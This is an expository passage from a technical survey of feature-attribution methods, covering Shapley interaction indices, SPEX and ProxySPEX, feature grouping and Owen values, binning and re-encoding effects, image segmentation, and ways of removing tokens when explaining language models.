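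*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) gave up the recursive condition to restore completeness. Its index assigns exactly m(S) to each set S smaller than the chosen order, and divides the term for each set larger than that order equally among its subsets of the chosen size. At order 2, for example, it splits a three-way term among the three pairs. Dhamdhere and colleagues accept that the scores for sets of the chosen size therefore mix effects involving different numbers of features. Raising the order reduces the mixing but lengthens the explanation.

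Faith-Shap uses the scores to predict the model's output. The scores of all subsets of S should add up to roughly v(S), so Tsai and colleagues choose the scores that minimise a weighted squared error over all S. The prediction must be exact when no feature or every feature is present. At order 1, the same weights produce ordinary Shapley values.

Suppose a lender gives 60 points to applicants who have a steady job, a clean record and savings, and nothing to anyone who lacks one of them. The only nonzero interaction term is 60, for all three features together. At order 2 the indices give these scores:

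| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Sum of all scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 20 | 30 | 150 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 20 | 60 |
| Faith-Shap | −10 | 30 | 60 |

All three indices give every pair a positive score, though no pair earns a bonus on its own. Faith-Shap also gives each feature −10, though no feature ever lowers the applicant's score. These negative scores improve the overall fit. For an applicant with two of the three features, the Faith-Shap scores add up to 10 points and the Shapley–Taylor scores to 20, while the true bonus is 0. For an applicant with only one feature, Faith-Shap is off by 10 and Shapley–Taylor is exact. Over all possible applicants, Faith-Shap has half the total squared error of Shapley–Taylor. At order 3, Faith-Shap and Shapley–Taylor both give 60 to the triple and 0 to everything else.

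The pair scores differ because each index weights the presence of the other features differently when averaging a pair's joint effect. Suppose each of the other features is present with probability q. At order 2, the Shapley interaction index weights all values of q equally. Shapley–Taylor uses the weight 2(1 − q), which emphasises inputs close to the baseline, and Faith-Shap uses 6q(1 − q), which emphasises values of q near 1/2. In the lender's model, a pair's joint effect is 60 points if the third feature is present and zero otherwise, so its average for a given q is 60q. The weighted average over all q is 30 points for the Shapley interaction index, 20 for Shapley–Taylor and 30 for Faith-Shap.

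The indices can also disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. Each person contributes 1 unit, and each pair loses 0.1 through poor cooperation. At order 2, Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the true 1 and −0.1. Shapley–Taylor gives each person 0, because one person working alone produces nothing. That leaves the whole payoff of 5.5 to be split among the 55 pairs, so each pair gets +0.1. The Shapley interaction index gives each person 0.5 and each pair 0.

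In this example, Faith-Shap describes most teams best, but its value of 0.95 is badly wrong for someone working alone, a case Shapley–Taylor gets right. The choice between them therefore depends on which combinations of features the reader cares about. A reader who wants to know the effect of adding a single feature to the baseline has good reason to prefer Shapley–Taylor.

Similar tools exist for gradients. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, as a continuous counterpart. It integrates second derivatives, which measure how the gradient for one feature changes with the value of another.

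All these indices take much more computation as the number of features grows. In their experiments, Dhamdhere and colleagues saved time by computing interactions only among features with high Shapley or IG scores. This shortcut can miss important interactions. In the admissions model, gender and department both score zero, so the shortcut would discard them even though their interaction decides the outcome.

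### Shapley residuals as a warning

Kumar and colleagues keep the single score for each feature and add a measure of how much that score leaves out. They represent each set of features as a corner of a cube, with an edge wherever adding one feature turns one set into another. To examine feature i, they write its marginal contribution on each edge where i is added and zero on every other edge. If i doesn't interact with any other feature, its contribution is the same on all of its edges, and they can assign a number to each corner so that the differences along the edges match these values exactly. Otherwise no exact match exists, and they find the closest one by least squares. The Shapley value of i is then the number at the corner with all features minus the number at the corner with none. The mismatches on the edges form its Shapley residual.

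For the average of two features, the residuals are zero. For AND, the residual on each of the four edges is 1/4 in size, and for OR the residuals are the same with opposite signs. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues report only the residual's overall size, scaled by the size of the marginal contributions. A reader could see from that number that AND and OR both have nonzero residuals, but could not tell the two apart.

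A residual can also be calculated for a group of features. If the features are independent and average zero, each has a Shapley value of 1 at the input (1, 1, 1) in both the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃. In the second model, x₁ has no residual and x₂ and x₃ each have one, but the pair {x₂, x₃} has none, so x₂ and x₃ interact only with each other.

Kumar and colleagues tried the method on a small decision tree that uses the light level and the hour to predict whether an office is occupied. At a light level of 320 and hour 10, the predicted probability is 0.01, compared with an average of 0.24. Fixing the light level first raises the average prediction by 0.16, while fixing it after the hour lowers it by 0.24. The Shapley value for light is the average of these two effects, −0.04, so light looks unimportant, but its residual is large because the effects have opposite signs and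 nearly cancel.

Under marginal removal, residuals describe only the model, but under conditional removal they also pick up correlations in the data (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023, *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value*), so even a linear model can have large residuals. Computing them requires v(S) for every set S, which limits the method to about 20 or 30 features. Kumar and colleagues left open whether people make better decisions when they see residuals.

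### Finding interactions among a thousand features

A movie review can have hundreds of words, far too many for methods that check every pair, triple and larger set. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important interactions without listing all the candidates. Its example is the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where single-feature methods give "never" and "fails" separate positive scores, although the words are positive only in combination.

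SPEX first runs the model on many versions of the text, each with some words masked (replaced with a placeholder). It records one number for each version. This is the score for a label if the model is a classifier, or a measure of how likely the model still is to produce its original answer if it writes text.

SPEX then writes these numbers as a Fourier sum. Each term belongs to a set of features and is multiplied by +1 if an even number of them are present and by −1 if an odd number are. For both AND and OR, the single-feature terms are −1/4, while the pair term is +1/4 for AND and −1/4 for OR. One can convert Fourier terms into m(T) or any of the indices above. Kang and colleagues search for Fourier terms because small errors in the outputs cause only small errors in these terms, whereas the formula for m(T) can amplify them.

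The method assumes that only a few Fourier terms are large and that most of those involve few features. It recovers them in four steps:

1. It chooses three groups of 256 masks. Each group ties the features together in random patterns, so that the Fourier terms fall into 256 bins and the terms in one bin add up. If large terms are rare, many bins contain only one.
2. It repeats each group with a chosen set of features flipped from hidden to visible or the reverse. A term changes sign if it shares an odd number of features with the flipped set. After several such repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the features in the term.
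3. It decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code of the kind used in digital communications, which tolerates some wrong signs.
4. It subtracts each term it has found from the other groups, which can leave other bins with a single large term, and continues until it finds no more.

Together, the terms form a simple function that predicts the model's output for any mask. Building this function for a 100-word input takes about 20,000 runs of the model, even though there are about 75 million possible five-word sets alone.

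Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on inputs of up to about 1,000 features. The tasks were classifying movie reviews, answering questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and answering questions that require counting or sorting the contents of a paragraph. They measured how well each explanation predicted the output on 10,000 random masks per input. On long inputs, SPEX did up to 20% better than single-feature methods. On short inputs, it roughly matched the best interaction indices, whose running time grew rapidly with length. For one question with 128 sentences of context, SPEX's top three-way interaction was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer.

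Kang and colleagues also studied a mistake by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model released in 2024. In a changed version of the trolley problem, the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The model still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among four words, these two plus "pulling" and "lever". They suggest that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. The interaction fits that explanation, but it shows only which words mattered jointly, and the model could have reacted to them for another reason.

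### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

Tens of thousands of runs are too many for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number by using a second regularity. In 20 samples from a review task and an image-captioning task, they removed one feature at a time from the set of each of the largest Fourier terms. On average, the smaller set also belonged to one of the largest terms more than 80% of the time.

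Decision trees learn such hierarchies well because they split on one feature and then refine the result with others. ProxySPEX therefore runs the language model on random masks and trains gradient boosted trees, an ensemble of small decision trees, to predict the outputs. It then calculates the trees' Fourier terms exactly, keeps the largest, and can adjust their sizes to better fit the recorded outputs. Butler and colleagues report that it matches the fidelity of SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Training the trees takes time, so the overall speed-up was about threefold for a small text model and fivefold for a larger image model. With the same number of runs, ProxySPEX predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than Lasso, which here fits one weight per feature.

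The comparison with Lasso is stronger evidence for interactions than a comparison with Shapley values. Lasso is fit to the same random masks as ProxySPEX, so its lower accuracy is mostly due to leaving out joint effects. Butler and colleagues note that Shapley values can predict the outputs on random masks worse than a constant guess, but Shapley values also give weight to inputs that keep nearly all or nearly none of their features, while a random mask usually hides about half.

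The hierarchy doesn't always hold. In the admissions model, the output is the same when neither or both features are present, and different when only one is. Its only nonzero Fourier term besides the constant is the one for the pair. In simulations, Butler and colleagues confirmed that the trees do worse on functions with a few large terms but no hierarchy. If the trees predict the model's output badly, the interactions extracted from them may not exist in the model.

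ProxySPEX can also treat a network's internal parts as features. Butler and colleagues switched off attention heads, the components that pass information between words, in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters as it answered questions on American history. Interactions between heads in the same layer made up a larger share of the effect in later layers. When the researchers removed many heads, the model kept more of its accuracy if they chose the heads with ProxySPEX rather than Lasso. Two heads that each look dispensable may back each other up, as in the OR model, so removing both can do damage that their individual scores don't predict.

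### How many terms a reader can use

In two of their tasks, Butler and colleagues needed only about 200 Fourier terms to match the fidelity of the full set. For a 400-word review, that is fewer entries than a list with one score per word, but the entries are harder to read. The same word can appear in dozens of them with different signs, and a Fourier term doesn't measure the effect of adding its features. Converting one five-word Fourier term produces 31 interaction terms m(T). Both research teams say that people find interactions slow to interpret.

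The number of terms also depends on the starting input. Suppose a spam filter flags any message that contains at least one of ten words, and a message contains all ten. This OR rule has 1,023 nonzero interaction terms, each either 1 or −1, when the starting input is an empty message. Grabisch and colleagues define a second set of terms that starts from the full input and removes features. The rule has only one nonzero term in this set, for removing all ten words. For a filter that requires all ten words, the counts are reversed. So a model may have a long list of interactions only because the chosen terms suit it badly.

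Fourier terms are a poor way to describe either filter, because each rule has 1,024 of them and all except the constant are tiny. A random mask keeps all ten words only once in 1,024 tries on average, so a method that learns from random masks would have little evidence of the rule that requires all ten, even though that rule fully explains the prediction.

For a single decision, showing a few large interactions is often worth making the explanation longer. "You got 60 points for having a steady job, a clean record and savings" is shorter than any of the order-2 lists and lets the applicant predict what would happen without the savings. When hundreds of small interactions contribute, it may be more useful to calculate from them the effect of a particular change the reader has in mind. Merging features can also help if they interact only with one another. In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, treating x₂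 and x₃ as one feature gives scores of 1 and 2, with no interaction left to divide.

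## How features are defined: columns, bins, pixels and regions

In the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, treating x₂ and x₃ as one feature leaves the score of x₁ at 1. In the model f(a, b, c) = a·b·c, merging a and b changes the score of c. At the input (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline, the output rises from 0 to 1 only when the last of the three features switches on. Each feature is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, and the values of a and b total 2/3. If a and b form one feature that switches on as a unit, each of the two remaining features is last in half the orders. The pair then scores 1/2 and c rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the model and the input have not changed.

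Grouping more columns into one feature can shift the attributions more. Suppose a lender gives a 60-point bonus to applicants who have both a steady job and three years of clean monthly repayments, and compares one such applicant with someone who has no job and 36 missed payments. If the repayment history is one feature, the job and the history get 30 points each. If each month has its own column, the bonus requires all 37 features, so each gets 60/37, or about 1.6 points. The repayments then get 58.4 points in total, and the job's share falls from half of the bonus to almost none because the lender stores the payments differently.

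### When merging changes a group's total

The interaction terms m(T), which measure the part of a joint effect that smaller sets don't account for, show exactly when this happens. Take a term that involves k members of the group and r features outside it. Shapley values split the term equally among its k + r features, so the group's members get k/(k + r) of it between them. After the merger the group counts as one feature, the term involves r + 1 features, and the group gets 1/(r + 1). The difference is

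k/(k + r) − 1/(r + 1) = r(k − 1) / [(k + r)(r + 1)]

Merging lowers the group's total by this fraction of a positive term and raises it by the same fraction of a negative one. For a·b·c, k is 2 and r is 1, so the fraction is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. For the monthly repayments, k is 36 and r is 1, so the fraction is 35/74, or 28.4 of the 60 points.

The fraction is zero if k is 1, because as many features share the term after the merger as before, and if r is 0, because the group gets the whole term either way. So merging changes nothing unless an interaction joins two or more members of the group to an outsider, and even then the shifts from different terms can cancel. If the model doesn't use a feature, adding that feature to a group therefore never changes the group's merged score.

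*The Shapley group value* (2014) proposes scoring a group by merging its members into a single player. Neither this score nor the sum of the members' Shapley values measures how much is lost when the group is removed. Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Sequential Elimination and Union Shapley Value for Group Assessment in Coalitional Games*, give an example with four people. A and B together produce one unit of a good, C and D together produce another, and nobody produces anything alone. Both methods give the pairs {A, B} and {A, C} a score of 1, but removing A and B eliminates one unit of output, while removing A and C eliminates both.

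Their alternative, the Union Shapley value, removes the group's members one at a time and adds up the Shapley value each has just before it is removed. A has a value of 1/2, and B has a value of 0 once A is gone, so {A, B} gets 1/2, while {A, C} gets 1. For a·b·c, the pair {a, b} gets 1/3, so 2/3, 1/2 and 1/3 are all defensible totals for the same pair. The Union Shapley value does not satisfy completeness, since adding the 1/3 for c brings the sum only to 2/3. It is therefore better for ranking groups than for dividing a prediction among them.

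### Owen values

An analyst who merges a and b may still want a score for each. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, provides one. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that it averages a feature's marginal contributions as the Shapley value does, but only over orders that keep each group's members together. Four of the six orders of a, b and c keep a and b together (abc, bac, cab and cba). Two of these end in c, one in a and one in b, so the Owen values are 1/2 for c and 1/4 each for a and b.

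In general, let B be the group that contains feature i, and let L be the number of groups. Then

Owenᵢ = Σ_H Σ_S w(|H|, L) × w(|S|, |B|) × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

where w(s, n) = s!(n − s − 1)!/n! is the ordinary Shapley weight. H runs over all sets of other groups, Q contains every feature in those groups, and S runs over the subsets of B without i. One weight covers the order of the groups and the other covers the order within B.

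The Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's merged score. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls this the quotient game property and notes that ordinary Shapley values lack it. But the analyst's grouping affects every score. If b is grouped with c instead of a, then a gets 1/2 and c gets 1/4, although the model treats all three features alike.

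### Grouping and re-encoding

IG gives a and b a total of 2/3 whether or not they form a group. Every point on the line from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1) has the form (α, α, α), so the gradient for each feature is α², which averages 1/3 along the line. Grouping a and b doesn't change the line because IG already moves all the features together.

Now suppose a programmer rewrites the model to take a single input m = a·b, so that the output is m·c. Every applicant gets the same output as before, but IG now gives 1/2 to m and 1/2 to c. On the old line, m equals α² while c equals α, so m rises mostly towards the end, when c is already large. The pair's score is the integral of c over the change in m:

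∫₀¹ α × 2α dα = 2/3

On the new line, m also equals α, and the integral becomes ∫₀¹ α dα = 1/2. In the original variables, this line is a curve on which a and b both equal √α.

Grouping keeps the model's inputs and combines their scores, whereas re-encoding replaces the inputs with other variables. Re-encoding even a single column can change IG scores. The earlier IG scores of 1/3 and 2/3 for x₁·x₂² become 1/2 and 1/2 if the table stores y = x₂² instead of x₂. Baseline Shapley gives 1/2 and 1/2 with either encoding, because it only sets a column to its input value or its baseline value, and a one-to-one recoding of the column preserves both.

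When the input is re-encoded, the baseline has to be re-encoded in the same way. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shifts every input by a constant and adjusts the network so that its predictions stay the same. Whether the IG scores also stay the same depends on the baseline, because a baseline of zeros represents a different picture after the shift.

### Late payments, counted in two ways

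One credit file might record how many payments were less than three months late and how many were later than that. Another might record the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. Each pair of columns can be worked out from the other. Chen, Chen and Ye (2024), in *Why Groups Matter*, argue that late payments as a group should get the same score in both files.

One of their models for the risk of default is

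f = σ(−10 + x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃)

where σ turns any number into a probability, x₁ counts the shorter delays, x₂ counts the longer ones, and x₃ is a feature outside the group. Take the input (0, 40, 20) and a zero baseline. Either x₂ or x₃ alone raises the risk from almost 0 to almost 1, and x₁ equals its baseline value. Baseline Shapley therefore gives late payments about 1/2. If the file has the total t = x₁ + x₂ in place of x₁, the same model reads σ(−10 + t + x₂ + x₃) and the input is (40, 40, 20). Any of the three columns is now enough on its own, so each gets about 1/3 and the late payments get 2/3. Part of that calculation uses an impossible file, with 40 long delays and a total of 0 late payments.

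IG gives the late payments about 0.8 in both files, because it divides the output of such a model in proportion to each column's share of the sum inside σ. The merged Shapley score is about 1/2 in both files.

Ratios cause trouble for IG as well. In a model of company bankruptcy, Chen, Chen and Ye replace retained earnings with the ratio of retained earnings to total assets. The group's summed Shapley values drop from 0.66 to 0.50 and its IG total from 0.58 to 0.49, though the comparison depends on treating 0/0 as 0 at the baseline. The effects of re-encoding on a group's total are:

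| Change to the columns | Summed Baseline Shapley | Merged Shapley | Summed IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-linear recoding of one column | Same | Same | Can change |
| Sums or differences within the group | Can change | Same | Same |
| Ratios within the group | Can change | Same | Can change |

The coding inside the group doesn't affect the merged score, because the calculation only switches the whole group on or off. The coding can still change the Owen values for the individual members.

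Another argument for merging features is that their separate scores can add up to less when an applicant's record gets worse. In the model σ(−10 + 10x₁ + 10x₂ − 10x₃), let x₁ and x₂ describe late payments and x₃ something that lowers the risk. With a zero baseline, raising x₁ from 2 to 4 while the others stay at 2 leaves the risk near 1. But the late payments' summed Shapley values fall from about 4/3 to 7/6, and their IG total falls from 2 to 1.5. Chen, Chen and Ye consider this absurd, although it happens because x₃ offsets less of the risk when there are more late payments. The Shapley value of x₃ moves from −1/3 to −1/6, and the late payments' total has to fall by the same amount because the overall sum hasn't changed. Still, an applicant comparing the two explanations would conclude that paying late more often had counted less against them. Merging the two late-payment features avoids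 this because their combined score stays at 1.

The same thing happened with a model trained on a public credit data set. When one payment went from 30 to 60 days late, the total attribution to late payments fell under both Baseline Shapley and IG, but not under Owen values. This is a good reason to merge columns that record one characteristic in interchangeable ways. The same reasoning doesn't apply to late payments and income, which have different units and no natural common coding, and Chen, Chen and Ye don't recommend merging those.

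### Is IG the only method that survives a change of coordinates?

Inside a neural network, the choice of variables is even less obvious. The activations of a hidden layer give the coordinates of a point, and the same point could be described along other axes. Apollo Research's *Interpretability* uses this freedom to defend IG. It starts from four requirements: completeness, linearity, dummy, and equal scores for networks that compute the same function. According to an earlier theorem, only averages over paths meet these requirements, although Lundstrom and colleagues found that such theorems need a further condition. Apollo adds a fifth requirement, that if one rotates the axes until the activation vector lies along a single axis, that axis should get all the credit.

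For the product x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), the rotated coordinates are u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and w = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. The output becomes (u² − w²)/2 and the input becomes (√2, 0). IG's straight path now runs along the u axis, so IG gives u a score of 1 and w a score of 0. Apollo argues in a proof sketch that any other path would give some credit to an inactive axis.

But Baseline Shapley also passes this test if it is recomputed in the rotated coordinates, because only u differs from its baseline value and so u gets the entire attribution. The uniqueness argument works only if the same path must be used in every coordinate system. This is a reasonable requirement when no set of axes is special, and the straight line meets it because it stays straight under any linear change of variables. This is why IG gave late payments the same total in both files. But the fifth requirement covers only rotations, and replacing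 a and b with their product is not a rotation.

Apollo Research also acknowledges a limit of the requirement. For a single input, the relevant direction is always that of the activation vector, so every input would become its own feature. To find directions that a network reuses, the researchers combine scores from many inputs, but the combined scores no longer satisfy completeness. One commenter doubted that completeness was desirable at all.

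### Cutting age into bins

Analysts often replace exact numbers with ranges, which loses information. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, trained an ensemble of decision trees on 46,144 census records from Virginia to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. When they explained one person's prediction with SHAP, age had the largest weight, 0.99. They then divided ages into 12 bins of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its bin. For the same model and person, the weight of age fell to 0.37 and its rank fell from first to fifth.

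They also imagined a lender who wants to hide the use of age from an auditor and controls the data the auditor sees. Over 300 rounds, a search algorithm adjusted the bin boundaries to push age as far down the importance ranking as it could, while keeping the explanations at least as consistent with the model's decisions as equal-width bins did. On this task and another about public health insurance, the search usually hid age better than equal-width bins did. Racial categories have no order, so they merged categories instead of adjusting boundaries. On the insurance task, putting White and Black people in one category brought the importance of race close to zero.

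The largest shifts, of up to 20 places in the rank of age, came from separate experiments in which Hwang and colleagues also binned the training data and trained a new model each time. These results are weaker evidence about explanations, because a model trained without exact ages may really depend on age less. The table starts with eight features, so a shift of 20 places is possible only because it has a separate yes-or-no column for each category of features such as race.

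This format, called one-hot encoding, is another choice of granularity. Hwang and colleagues point out that an explanation may credit a medical prediction to both "smoker: yes" being 0 and "smoker: no" being 1, which are the same fact. They score race as a whole by adding up the scores of its columns. By the merging formula, this gives the same total as treating race as one feature, unless an interaction joins two or more race columns to something else, such as income.

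Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) prove in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* that methods such as SHAP produce the same scores for any two models whose outputs match on every possible input. So if binning changes the scores while the person, the data and the method stay the same, it must have changed the function being explained. SHAP is then explaining the model together with the binning step, and this combination treats everyone in a bin alike.

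Suppose a lender's model adds two points for each year of age, and the average applicant is 42. A 30-year-old loses 24 points for age relative to that average. If the lender instead groups ages into two bins, "below 50" and "50 and over", represented by the ages 38 and 58, and the average of the binned ages is also 42, the same applicant loses 2 × 4 = 8 points. The loss is 16 points smaller because the binned function scores this applicant 16 points higher than the model does. Those points are not reassigned to another feature.

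Hwang and colleagues measure fidelity as the share of people for whom the scores still add up to the model's original decision. Fidelity was 88.6% with two age bins on the income task, so the explanation implied the opposite decision for more than one person in ten. It rose to 94.6% with seven bins and was at least 98% for the merged race categories. But this is a weak test, because the binned explanation counts as faithful if the 30-year-old would be refused with or without the extra 16 points. Comparing the sum of the scores with the model's exact output for that applicant would reveal the 16 missing points. An auditor who receives only binned data can't make that comparison, so the attack is a practical concern, though it doesn't reveal a flaw in the Shapley formula.

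### Pixels, patches, superpixels and objects

A table comes with columns, but a photograph has no given features larger than a pixel. Covering one pixel rarely affects a prediction, since most of the information in an image lies in relationships among many pixels. Removal methods therefore usually cover larger regions, such as square patches from a grid, superpixels or whole objects. SLIC, a common superpixel algorithm, places centres on the image and repeatedly assigns each pixel to the nearest one in colour and position. *Beyond Pixels* (2024) replaces the superpixels in LIME with regions produced by large segmentation models.

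The choice of regions can matter more than the formula that turns outputs into scores. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) tested more than 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and formula on three image classifiers and 1,000 photographs. They covered each photograph step by step, once starting with the lowest-scoring pixels and once with the highest-scoring, and measured the gap in the classifier's average confidence between the two runs. With thousands of random masks, the formulas of LIME, SHAP and two other methods produced average gaps between 24.0 and 25.8 percentage points. Switching between a grid and SLIC made a significant difference, as did softening the edges of regions so that each pixel got its own score. A comparison of two attribution methods with their default settings may therefore mostly reflect differences in their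 segmentations.

Poorly chosen regions can hide a feature that a model relies on. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) applies LIME to a network that sorts scanned documents into types such as invoices, budgets and forms. Many of the scans carry an identification code that reveals the type, and earlier studies had found that classifiers rely on it. With the boxes around pieces of text as features, the code ranked first in the explanations of 15 out of 60 documents. With SLIC superpixels, it was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39.

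Telnoff and colleagues suggest that the superpixels absorb the code into the surrounding background. That can't be the whole explanation, because merging a feature with pixels that the model ignores shouldn't lower its score. Two other causes probably contribute. One is that several superpixels may each contain a piece of the code and share its credit, as in one of the paper's example documents. The other is that the scores were noisier with SLIC. Rankings from repeated runs had an average correlation of 0.79 for SLIC, 0.93 for text boxes and 0.98 for a plain grid of 16 rectangles. LIME's linear model explained only 22% of the variation in the network's output with SLIC, but 56% with text boxes.

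The grid's high consistency suggests that the number of regions matters as well as their shape. When the researchers combined text boxes with increasingly fine grids for the rest of the page, the correlation fell to 0.62. Text boxes also had an advantage because LIME never blacked out the background. In a test that restores regions from most to least important, text boxes alone scored 0.76, but adding the rest of the page as one more region lowered the score to 0.18.

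Dividing an image into more regions means that more masks are needed to explain it. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) describes how LIME's explanations of the same image become more confused as the number of superpixels rises from 50 to 200. A random mask hides about half of the superpixels, and this share varies less from one mask to the next when there are more superpixels. The network's outputs then vary less too, which leaves little variation for estimating each superpixel's effect.

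Smaller regions can also make removal less effective. LIME covers a superpixel with its own average colour, and *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) points out that small regions tend to have nearly uniform colour. Covering such a region barely changes the image, so the region scores close to zero even if the network depends on it. Using a fixed colour such as black avoids this but favours regions that contrast with black, as in the killer whale example.

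Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that fine regions can break up evidence that only works in combination, while coarse regions mix parts of an object with background and redundant detail. One of their methods starts with coarse groups, tests them alone and in pairs, and then returns to the fine regions to complete the ranking. Another searches directly for the best set of a fixed number of fine regions. Because it returns a set instead of a list of scores, it doesn't have to divide the joint effect among those regions.

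### Hierarchies of regions

Owen values use coarse and fine regions together. For example, an image can be divided into a car and its background, the car into parts, and the parts into pixels. When the calculation scores a feature, it includes or leaves out each outside group as a whole, so it skips most combinations. For 50 features, ordinary Shapley values need the model's outputs for 2⁵⁰ sets, about a million billion. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) gives a figure of 4,096 when the 50 features are in a three-level hierarchy, with two groups, five parts in each group and five features in each part.

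The SHAP software includes a method of this kind that cuts the image into rectangles, always halving the longer side. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy from the image itself. It starts with single pixels and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions whose union has the smallest combination of colour range, area and perimeter. It then explains the prediction by splitting regions, starting with the whole image. When it splits a region into T₁ and T₂, it averages the contribution of T₁ with T₂ absent and with T₂ present, and does the same for T₂. Each split takes two more runs of the model, and the software uses its limited number of runs on the regions with the highest scores.

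Across seven experiments with different models and images, the colour-based hierarchy generally did better than rectangles. On one standard classifier, rectangles were slightly better at restoring the prediction with the highest-scoring regions, but the colour-based regions were better at destroying it. Twenty people each ranked explanations of four images by helpfulness, putting the colour-based version first 51% of the time and the rectangles first 6% of the time.

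Some of this success has little to do with the classifier. Regions that follow colour boundaries tend to match the outlines of objects, so they look convincing and do well on tests that compare explanations with those outlines. One experiment avoids this problem by replacing the network with a formula that returns the visible share of the object's pixels. The formula is additive, so with unlimited runs each pixel would get the same score under either hierarchy. The colour-based version did better in this experiment because it came closer to the correct scores with the same number of runs.

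When regions interact, the hierarchies can give the same patch different scores, however many runs the software makes. Suppose a classifier recognises a whale only if three patches of whale and one patch of sea are all visible. If the hierarchy first separates the whale from the sea, the sea patch gets a score of 1/2. If it first cuts the image in half, with two whale patches on one side and the third whale patch and the sea on the other, the sea patch gets 1/4.

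## Text: tokens, spans and ways of taking words away

Choosing features and a way to remove them is harder for text than for photographs, where the analyst can start from pixels, group them into regions and cover a region with a colour. A language model reads tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these pieces, mostly according to how often strings of letters occurred in the data used to build it. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may be four or five. The pieces needn't mean anything, and another model's tokenizer may cut the same surname in different places.

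Text also has no natural value for "no word here". An average can stand in for a missing income, but there is no average of "not" and "very". The model turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. One can average embeddings or set them to zero, but the result usually doesn't correspond to any word.

### What the model receives when a word is missing

To measure what "not" contributes to a model's output for the review "not bad", one can remove the word in at least seven ways, each of which makes a different comparison.

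| Way of removing a word | What the model receives | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A shorter text, with later words moved forward | What if the writer had left the word out? |
| Mask token | A marker in the word's place | What if the text showed that a word was there, but not which one? |
| Padding or end-of-sequence token | A formatting symbol in the word's place | What if this symbol stood there instead? |
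| Blocked attention | The word, in a position that no other position can read | What if the word's information could not spread? |
| Zero embedding | A list of zeros | What if the position held no signal in the embedding? |
| Another word | A different real text | Why this word rather than that one? |
| Resampling | Many texts, each with a likely word in the gap | What if one had to guess the word from the rest? |

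Deleting a word is a way to answer the question a writer would ask, but it changes more than that word. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) avoids deletion because later tokens change position and the text has to be tokenized again, which can change the tokens of neighbouring words. Many tokenizers use one token for "bad" at the start of a text and another for "bad" after a space, so deleting "not" from the review "not bad" may also change the token for "bad".

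Lan and colleagues instead block attention to the missing word, so that no position receives information from it and every other token keeps its place. The block has to apply in every layer, starting with the first, because otherwise neighbouring positions will already contain some of the word's information.

A mask token is most defensible as a baseline when the model was trained with one. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies IG to a diffusion language model, which is trained to fill in words replaced by a mask token. For this model the mask means "no information at this position", so it is a sensible baseline. Training includes only the two ends of IG's path from mask to word, not the embeddings between them, so the paper is only partly right that the path runs through states familiar from training.

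Most chat models only learn to predict the next token and may never be trained on mask tokens. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) still uses them for language models, for example to replace "green" in "He is a green hand". The paper argues that this removes the word's meaning without giving the model an unfamiliar input, but the mask is itself an unfamiliar input if the model never learned what it stands for.

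In *COFT*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) use masks to reduce bias. They compare a model's next-word predictions for a prompt such as "Police stopped a Latino driver for a broken taillight" with its predictions when a mask hides the ethnicity. They reject deletion because it shifts the positions of later tokens, and they reject swapping in another ethnicity because it adds a new attribute instead of removing one. A phrase of two tokens gets two masks, which keeps the two prompts aligned but reveals the length of the hidden phrase. Their objection to swapping doesn't apply when someone wants to compare two specific words, for example to find out why the model answered differently for "he" than for "she".

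Padding tokens fill the empty places when software processes texts of different lengths together. The software normally blocks attention to them, so a model has little chance to learn what they mean. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which attributes outputs to tokens using gradients, replaces words with padding in one of its tests. It avoids beginning-of-sequence and end-of-sequence tokens, which mark where a text starts and stops, because they can be attention sinks, positions that attract a lot of attention whatever the text is about. However, the Qwen models in that test use the same token for padding and end-of-sequence, so the two are not fully separate.

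Using a zero embedding as the baseline avoids having to choose a replacement token, but the model still processes the zeros as input, and it was not trained to treat them as a missing token.

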